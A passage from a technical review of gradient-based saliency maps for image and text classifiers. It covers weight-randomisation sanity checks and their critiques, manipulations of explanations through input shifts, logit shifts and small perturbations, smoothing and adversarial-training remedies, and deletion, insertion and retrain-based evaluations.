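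The gradient of a convolutional network can trace edges on its own, so multiplication by the input can't explain everything. The paper analyses a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each location and a final sum over all locations. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a uniform region, every pixel has the same pattern of active ReLUs around it and so the same gradient, but at an edge the pattern differs, so the gradient can differ too.

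A one-dimensional version shows the effect. Let the filter compute three times the middle pixel minus its two neighbours, and slide it over a row with the brightness values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. At the last dark pixel the filter gives 3 − 1 − 5 = −3, so that ReLU is off, while all the others are on. Ignoring the two ends of the row, the gradient is as follows:

| Pixel | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
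|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is the same in the dark and bright regions and differs only around the boundary between them. This filter is untrained, and a random one can have the same effect. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but do not prove it.

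Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. Consistent with this, when Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced much the same maps as for the full photograph.

### What passing means

The plain gradient is almost mathematically guaranteed to pass the test. Two functions with the same gradient at every input differ only by a constant, so resetting the weights must change the gradient somewhere unless it changes the network's output by at most a constant. The test is more informative for methods that alter the backward pass or multiply by the input, since they have no such guarantee.

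A method can pass these tests without explaining the model correctly, because a pass shows only that its maps depend on the model. For example, if a passing method's ranking were reversed, so that the least important pixel came first, it would still pass. The reversal would apply to the maps from both the trained and the randomised network, so the rank correlation between them would not change.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied five explanation methods, including gradient saliency, to 11 image networks, using chest X-rays and photographs of pets. Pretraining the networks on other images made the explanations depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently move the highlighted pixels into the regions that people had marked as relevant. Greater dependence on the weights therefore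 does not guarantee better agreement with those regions, which are themselves an imperfect standard.

### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) published the first objection, *A Note about*, in reply to an earlier workshop version of the study. They attributed the apparent insensitivity of integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis.

One choice was to include the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image and always score zero. Shared zeros raise a rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if the same half of their positions are set to zero, and at about 0.98 if the same 80 percent are. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at around 0.4. They could explain the remaining correlation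 too, because multiplying the digit by random numbers gives 0.424 on average.

The other choice was to take absolute values. With signs and all pixels included, the correlation fell to zero.

Sundararajan and Taly cautioned that none of this makes integrated gradients trustworthy. They also acknowledged that people look at pictures rather than correlations, and that how viewers interpret the change in signs needs more study. The workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), now carries a note saying that the full study addresses their concerns. The full study reports the correlation both with and without signs, which is why its results for integrated gradients are mixed. The dispute largely doesn't affect the plain gradient, which isn't multiplied by the input and can be nonzero at black pixels.

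### The choice of task

A map can also stay the same after the network is randomised because it highlights the right region both times. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random convolutional network already picks up some visual structure, so its map may highlight the digit, which is also what a trained network should use. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task therefore confounds the test, and that photographs with one centred object may have the same problem.

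They built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random one would respond to:

- *Half digits.* They deleted the bottom half of a random half of the digits and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete.
- *Digits with shapes.* They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99 percent accuracy.
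- *Pairs of photographs.* They put two small photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Their network reached an accuracy of about 77 percent.

In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, the guided backpropagation maps from trained networks clearly differed from those of random networks, as the plain gradient maps did. Both methods also highlighted the object that determined the label in the shapes and the paired photographs. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

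Their evidence is a set of example maps compared by eye, the kind of judgement the 2018 study warned against. Still, a method that highlights the shape for one network and the digit for another must depend on the model somehow, so the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model looks too strong. That doesn't make the method safe to use on ordinary images, because someone debugging the bone-age network would still have got practically the same map from a working model and a random one.

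### Noise and surviving layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation does badly when a network's weights are reset. But on three image networks, blurring the regions it ranked highest lowered the class probability much more than blurring those ranked highest by the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The blurring test used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with up to 30 patches blurred in each (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, preprint of the same paper).

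The comparison may favour guided backpropagation, because the method picks out edges and blurring a patch removes them. Deletion tests have other weaknesses, which the authors partly acknowledge. Their explanation of the contradiction doesn't depend on the blurring, though. It concerns how the test measures similarity and what resetting does to a network.

SSIM is a product of two fractions, computed for matching patches of the maps A and B:

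SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the average score in a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If one map is noise, the covariance is about zero, and the second fraction shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is tiny when the scores vary a lot. Noise therefore gets an almost perfect result on the randomisation test, which rewards low similarity, although it explains nothing. The 2018 study had already found these near-zero similarities in its calibration, but used them to show that a *high* similarity is meaningful.

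Gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate so much that their statistics resemble noise. If a plain gradient map has low similarity to the original after resetting the network's weights, the cause may therefore be the map's dependence on the weights, noise in the map, or both, and the similarity score can't distinguish between them.

The other part of the explanation is that the lower layers keep their trained weights until the end of the cascading test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are reset. Strongly active features also tend to stay influential. Suppose one of two equal-sized groups of units has activations at least ten times as large as the other's. If random weights on the next layer give the strong group a positive total contribution, the chance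 that the weak group's total is larger is at most about 3 percent.

In networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, resetting one layer may barely change the network's output. Binder and colleagues found that the logits of a ResNet-34, an image network of this type, were clearly correlated before and after such a reset. A faithful explanation should then also change little, and a method could lower its similarity only by becoming less faithful.

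Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should depend on the weights. They recommend using the similarity score only to test whether resetting the weights has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right. The plain gradient would still pass, but a larger drop in similarity would not show that it is a better explanation.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these problems. They began by reversing the order, so that the layers nearest the input were reset first. In either order, the accuracy of their networks fell to chance after one layer was reset, but the maps changed more with the new order. Even guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected, now showed a clear dependence on the weights.

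Their *smooth* version of the test reduces noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained network's maps with the randomised one's. The similarity scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed. Part of the gradient's good result had therefore come from noise. But most of the gap between methods remained. The largest difference in SSIM fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging 50 copies does not remove all the noise, so these figures may understate its role.

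The *efficient* version drops the comparison between maps altogether. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores spread evenly over the bins and low when most of them fall into a few. The result is the relative increase after all the weights have been reset:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. The reasoning is that a random network should produce a less orderly map. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 finding. Hedström and colleagues also included a random control, which generally scored lower than under the original test, as it should. In some settings, however, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked slightly below the control.

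The efficient version can also miss changes in a map. It measures how orderly the map is by its entropy, which stays the same when the scores move to different pixels, so a method could highlight completely different places after randomisation and still show no effect.

Hedström and colleagues then scored each version of the test from 0 to 1 for giving stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across settings, the smooth version between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. The two revised versions scored higher on average, but not every difference was statistically significant. They report that every method they examined changes at least somewhat with the weights, and so passes the yes-or-no test.

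### From images to text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) reset two networks layer by layer from the top. One was an Inception network for images, and the other was BERT, a transformer for text, which they had fine-tuned to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. For each network they computed integrated gradients with the usual final multiplication by the change in input and without it.

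On images, the maps made without the multiplication looked random from the third reset layer onwards, and their SSIM was almost half that of the usual form. On text, the median cosine similarity between the original and later explanations was close to zero for both forms. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The authors conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images.

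They give two reasons. First, the vector that represents a word has no visible outline to carry over into the map. Second, they added up the scores for all the numbers in each word's vector to get a single score per word, so positive and negative scores largely cancelled.

The contrast between images and text is weaker than it looks, because the main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. In the appendix, Kokhlikyan and colleagues also report rank correlations, which keep the signs, and the results for the two kinds of data are similar. The correlations for images fell close to zero after the first reset, with or without the multiplication, and the median for text was also close to zero. The samples were small, with ten random resets per layer for one input and averages over ten inputs as a check.

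The second reason applies only when the scores are summed. The other common rule takes the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, so positive and negative slopes can't cancel. A word whose vector always produces large slopes could then keep its high rank even in a random network. The result for summed integrated gradients therefore doesn't show how the usual gradient map for text would fare.

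### Reruns in 2026

The test is still used regularly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reset only the last three layers of VGG-16. Plain gradient maps from before and after the reset had similarities of 0.188, 0.416 and 0.353 on three measures, well above what unrelated maps would score. Some similarity is expected under Binder and colleagues' argument, since all the layers below were still trained. SplitLRP, another of the methods tested, clearly failed, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two of the measures.

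*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the cascading test to a network that recognises diseases in crops, using 40 apple images and rank correlation:

| Layers reset | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next blocks down | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. This may be true, but the similarity score drops from 0.81 to 0.32 exactly when the resetting reaches deeper feature layers. The earlier high scores could equally mean that those layers, which were still trained, determined most of the map. SmoothGrad also removes noise that would otherwise have lowered its score.

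*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found that, for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), the choice of similarity measure can change whether a map passes the test. After a full reset, the map built into the model had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests a clear failure. The other measures suggest the opposite, as the two maps shared only 10.9 percent of their top tenth of patches, when chance would give 10 percent, and their rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the lists 5, 6, 5, 6 and 6, 5, 6, 5 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank their elements in opposite orders.

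*Playing the network backward* (2026) left out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. In its cascading test on ImageNet photographs, once the weights of a ResNet-50 were fully random, the network's output no longer depended on the image regions that LIME and KernelSHAP switch on and off. Both methods returned a constant map, which by convention counts as a similarity of 0, a perfect score. A constant map fairly describes a network whose output doesn't depend on those regions, but a method that always returned one for random networks would get the same score, whatever its maps showed for trained networks.

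## Same prediction, different map

The randomisation tests changed the network and checked whether the map changed too. Other tests kept the prediction the same and checked whether the map also stayed the same, as it arguably should. The plain gradient passes when only the encoding of the input changes, but it can fail badly when someone alters the logits or makes tiny changes to the image.

### A constant added to every input

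Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. The second network needed no training. A unit in the first layer computes w · x + b, and if m is the constant added to the input, changing the bias to b − w · m cancels it:

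w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

All later layers then receive the same numbers as before, and both networks have an accuracy of 98.3 percent.

The gradient depends on the weights and on which ReLUs are active. The shift changes neither, so the two gradient maps are identical. Gradient times input multiplies this same gradient by different pixel values. Take a single unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives one white pixel and one black pixel:

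| Encoding | Pixel values | Bias | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black 0, white 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Black −1, white 0 | (0, −1) | 1 | 2 | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |

In the first encoding the white pixel gets all the credit, and in the second the black pixel does.

Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by x − x′, the difference from the reference input. If the reference input shifts along with the image, neither this difference nor the map changes. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this with a black reference image (0 in the first encoding, −1 in the second). With an all-zero reference input, the maps differed. But zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the two maps measure change from different images. The experiment therefore shows how easily rescaling the data can change what a reference input represents,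 more than it shows an error in the formula.

The same weakness allows deliberate deception. Kindermans and colleagues solved (x + m) × gradient = desired map for the shift m that would give one digit any desired map under gradient times input. They chose a drawing of a cat and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat then appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients, even with the black reference image. The method needs a fully connected first layer, where every unit has its own bias. A convolutional filter has one bias for all locations, so it can't cancel a shift that varies across the image.

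SmoothGrad averages maps made by another method, so it passes the test when that method is the plain gradient and fails when it is gradient times input. The plain gradient's advantage holds only for added constants, because multiplying an input by a constant changes its slope, as in the earlier example with centimetres and decimetres.

Because of implementation invariance, rewriting a network's weights without changing its function also leaves the gradient with respect to the input unchanged. For example, doubling the query weights of a transformer's attention head and halving its key weights changes no output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that such rewriting can put the gradients with respect to the *weights* in any order. Engineers use these gradients to decide which heads to remove, and in one case, two equivalent versions of a text classifier had accuracies of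 50.92 and 94.84 percent after this kind of pruning.

### A function added to every logit

Most saliency maps use the gradient of a logit, but the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every input and still have completely different logit-gradient maps, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*.

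The softmax computes the probability of class c as e^(S_c) / Σ_k e^(S_k). Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by e^(g(x)), which cancels out. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of g. Suppose a network has two inputs, both equal to 1, and the logits S_A = 3x₁ + x₂ and S_B = x₁ + 2x₂. A second network adds g = 10x₂ to both:

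| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of A and B | 4 and 3 | 14 and 13 |
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of logit A | (3, 1) | (3, 11) |
| Gradient of logit B | (1, 2) | (1, 12) |
| Gradient of the probability of A | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) |

The logit map for A ranks x₁ first in one network and x₂ first in the other, although both networks give the same probabilities for every input.

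Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG-19, an image network trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps based on the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the photograph, whether it showed a football or a dog, while maps based on the probabilities stayed the same.

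This was sabotage, but a similar term could arise by accident. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so g doesn't change it, and further training would not remove g. Lerma and Lucas suggest that ordinary networks may therefore contain such terms, but they don't show an example.

Differentiating the probability solves this problem because the gradient of g then cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent for Grad-CAM before its final ReLU, where the map based on a probability is a weighted sum of differences between that class's map and the maps for the other classes. Using the probability also removes evidence that the classes share. A probability-based map for "greyhound" may leave out much of what identifies the animal as a dog if the only serious alternative is a whippet.

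The larger problem is that the gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can then easily dominate the gradient of the loss. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, suggest using the logarithm of the probability instead, although in preliminary tests it rarely made a noticeable difference. With two classes, the logarithm's gradient is (1 − P_A) times the difference between the logit gradients, so it is still tiny at a probability of 0.999. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for integrated gradients. Using the difference between two logits, as in the earlier example of greyhound and whippet, avoids both problems, but the user has to choose which class to compare with.

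A saliency map computed from probabilities can still be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while each slope can change by up to 10. Models can even agree exactly on all real data and have different gradients at those data points, which matters for the forecasting models discussed later.

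Logit gradients often look sensible, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a trained classifier's logits also describe roughly how typical an image is of each class. The gradient of the "dog" logit would then show which changes make the image more typical of dog photographs, rather than what separates dogs from other classes.

To test this, they trained image networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network was trained to describe typical images better, another to describe them worse, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average colour. Accuracy held up best with maps from the first and third networks and worst with maps from the second. This was also true when they used all the maps to choose pixels for the same ordinary network. That network's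 own gradient did worse than the gradients of the first and third networks. A map from a different network can only do better by capturing something general about the images, such as where the object is. The result supports their hypothesis, but it also suggests that a map's score in this test depends on more than its faithfulness to the network being explained.

They conclude that practitioners should avoid tools based on logit gradients. This follows from their argument for a single logit, but not for the difference between two logits, because adding g to both leaves their difference unchanged.

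### Changes too small to see

Altering the image can also change the map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, had classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, and kept only changes that left the predicted label the same. One attack lowered the scores of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third drew the map towards a chosen region. In a photograph that the network labelled "trailer truck", this third attack shifted the map to a cloud above the truck.

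When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, the original and new maps shared on average less than 30 percent of their top 1,000 pixels for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The targeted attacks reduced the overlap much further, and integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

An overlap of 30 percent means the maps still had a good deal in common, because two unrelated rankings of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 2 percent of their top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so a viewer would notice less of a difference than the overlap suggests, except after a targeted attack.

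Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the entire map. They adjusted a photograph step by step to make its map resemble a target while keeping the photograph and the network's output almost unchanged. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. In another, they made the map display a message that it had been manipulated. They tested 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The changes to the images were hardly visible, every predicted label stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

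### Why the map can move so far

A simple example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.99, it returns 1 and its gradient is (1, 0), because the output equals x₁ and small changes in x₂ don't affect it. If x₂ rises to 1.01, the output becomes 1.01 and the gradient becomes (0, 1). The output has barely changed, but all the importance has moved from x₁ to x₂.

A ReLU network can compute this function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and large networks contain many such switches. As Sarpong and Commey note, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, while its gradient is piecewise constant. The output is like a surface made of flat panels, and the gradient is the slope of the panel the input is on. A small step across an edge between panels barely changes the output but can completely change the gradient.

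Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of curvature. The inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. The number of input features matters too, since thousands of invisible pixel changes can add up to a large effect. This is consistent with Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that the small images of CIFAR-10 were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

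### An unstable map or an unstable model

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and that the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile. This is clearly true of the function that returns the larger number.

*Respect the model* (2024) draws the opposite conclusion, that a map doesn't show the cues the model relies on if the map can change while the prediction stays almost the same. Nielsen and colleagues similarly argue that a crucial property of any explanation method is that small changes that don't affect the decision should not significantly change the map.

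Both sides have a point, because they use the map for different purposes. The gradient correctly measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the input, but the measurement may hold only for changes smaller than ordinary camera noise. A doctor deciding where to take a biopsy needs a map that also holds for a nearly identical scan, so the map is unreliable for that purpose even if every number in it is correct.

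Stability isn't evidence of faithfulness, however. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score for how little a map changes under small random noise. The gradient of a linear model scores perfectly because it is the same for every input, but a method that returned the same map for every image and every network would also score perfectly.

### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the network as it is and smooths only the explanation. To compute the map, they replace each ReLU with a softplus, which has a gentle bend where the ReLU has a corner:

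softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β makes the bend more gradual, and they found that a value of about 1 works well. They also proved an upper limit, proportional to β, on how much the gradient's direction can change between nearby inputs with the same output.

In the example that takes the larger of two numbers, a softplus with β = 1 gives both inputs a slope of about 0.5, whether x₂ is 0.99 or 1.01. This map is stable, and many people would find it a better explanation because the two numbers are almost tied. But it is the gradient of a different function, and no tiny change to x₁ or x₂ affects the original output at that rate.

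SmoothGrad has a similar effect to the softplus method. For a network with a single layer, the two are equivalent if SmoothGrad averages over infinitely many copies of the input with suitable noise. The softplus method is faster because it needs one backward pass instead of 10 to 50. In the experiments, both methods recovered maps close to the originals from manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues found such attacks much less effective, but smoothing did not rule them out.

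### Retraining the network

Another remedy is to change the network through adversarial training. Each training step first searches for a small change to the image that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. This is meant to protect predictions, but *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that more robust networks also have more interpretable saliency maps.

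The maps are also sparser, with high scores for fewer pixels. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01 and three pixels have slopes of 3, −2 and 1, the worst combination of changes moves the network's output by 0.01 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.06. Training against such changes therefore penalises the sum of the absolute slopes, which tends to push many of them to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks and a close relative of adversarial training, in the limit of infinite data, infinitely many units and vanishingly small attacks. The cleaner map accurately describes a different network, so it doesn't reveal anything that noise had hidden in the original network's map.

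Adversarial training only weakly controls the attribution map. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, show that it limits the sum of the changes in attribution, so a rise of 5 for one pixel and a fall of 5 for another can cancel. They instead penalise the changes directly. In their example photograph of a windflower, an attack on integrated gradients left 0.1 percent of the top 1,000 pixels in place for an ordinary network, but about 60 percent for networks trained with the penalty. This is a single illustrative image, though they report more stable attributions on all four datasets they tested.

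Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network by training with an added block that blurs the feature maps after an early layer. Adversarial training made the gradient maps sparser and more stable under random noise. But it also increased how much the maps changed relative to the change in the logits, a ratio the table below calls instability. Blurring reduced this instability, though not to the level of an ordinary network.

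They then asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for 20 images. The students saw a map from each of the three networks, in random order and without knowing which network it came from. They rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision (sufficiency) and whether it made them trust the classification. They also chose the most comprehensible map from sets of three.

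| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Instability on Fashion MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability on CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Mean sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Mean trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
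| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The ratings are good evidence that people with relevant training find the new maps clearer, although the highest averages are only slightly above the middle of the scale. They are little evidence of faithfulness, because the students couldn't know what the networks used. Some praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility. The study also didn't include misleading maps, such as the output of an edge detector, to test whether a clean picture would get high ratings regardless of the network, and it didn't ask the students to predict what the networks would do.

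Students trusted the ordinary networks' classifications least, although those networks were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others on both datasets.

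## Deleting the highlighted inputs and retraining the network

Many papers on image explanation test a map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest, rather than by asking people. In terms of the shop example, this tests whether the prediction needs those pixels, so the plain gradient can do badly on this test even if it is right about sensitivity.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The two scores in common use come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. The deletion score takes four steps:

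1. Run the network on the intact photograph and record the probability of the class.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour, run the network again and record the new probability.
3. Repeat with the next-highest pixels until the whole picture is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A small area means that the probability fell early, which counts in the map's favour. Suppose a photograph consists of four patches and two maps rank them differently:

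| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Average of random orders | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area for map A is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30. Each number in the brackets is the average of two neighbouring probabilities. Map B does slightly worse than chance, which is visible only by comparison with the last row.

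The insertion score, which Gu and colleagues used, restores pixels instead of deleting them, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. If the probability rises from 0.1 through 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.9, the area is 0.625.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas for insertion because sharp-edged regions on a blank canvas can create false evidence. An oval region, for example, might look like a balloon. For deletion they kept the constant colour, since a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. They describe the aim of deletion as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This is a strange aim for a test of explanations, because the constant-colour patches alone may fool the classifier.

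The paper that introduced RISE reports a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727 for the method, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, using a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs. RISE builds its map by covering random parts of the image thousands of times and recording the class probability each time, so it measures nearly the same thing as the test. The comparison included neither the plain gradient nor a random ordering.

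### Two reasons for a falling score

When highlighted pixels are deleted, the network's score may fall because evidence is missing or, as Bastings and Filippova pointed out, only because the damaged photograph is unlike the training data. To measure how much the damage alone can matter, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from about 77 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, but the first network couldn't use it.

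Replacing the deleted inputs with realistic values would avoid the problem, but experimenters know the true distribution of the data only when they generate it themselves, as in some time series benchmarks.

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images. The new network can learn during training that the average colour carries no information. Lower accuracy on the damaged test images indicates a better map.

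They used ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Birdsnap (about 47,000 photographs of birds) and Food 101 (about 76,000 photographs of dishes). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels and trained five networks on each modified dataset. They also ran a reverse test that kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the rest, for a total of 540 modified datasets and 2,700 networks.

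They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three methods that combine the slopes from 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad averages the slopes, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel has slopes of 3 and −3 in two noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and the other two give it 9. They also tested two controls that don't depend on the network, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges.

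The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks after the removal of 90 percent of the pixels. Lower is better for the map.

| Pixels ranked by | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random control | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
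| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The three basic methods did worse than the random control. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which needs 15 times as much computation as the plain gradient, did even worse on the two smaller datasets. Accuracy after retraining was 65.02 percent on Birdsnap and 83.14 percent on Food 101, almost as high as with no removal. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random control by a wide margin.

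### The effect of the sign

The plain gradient did poorly in large part because Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by their signed slopes, so a pixel with a slope of −5 ranked below one with a slope of 0. When they removed the top 90 percent, the pixels with the most negative slopes remained. The usual saliency map takes absolute values and would have ranked many of those pixels near the top.

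The reverse test supports this explanation. On Food 101, networks trained on only the top tenth of pixels as ranked by the plain gradient reached 78.82 percent accuracy, and networks trained on only the bottom tenth reached 78.36 percent. A random tenth gave about 68 percent. For SmoothGrad, the top and bottom tenths gave 83.30 and 83.14 percent. Both ends of the signed ranking evidently hold more information about the class than randomly chosen pixels do, so the ranking is bound to score badly on a test that removes one end and leaves the other.

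When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which ranks pixels in the same order as their absolute values, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Simonyan and colleagues defined the saliency map using absolute values, so it is wrong to call their method worse than random. The improvement over random is still small, though, and squaring alone doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared did so much better.

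### Objections to retraining

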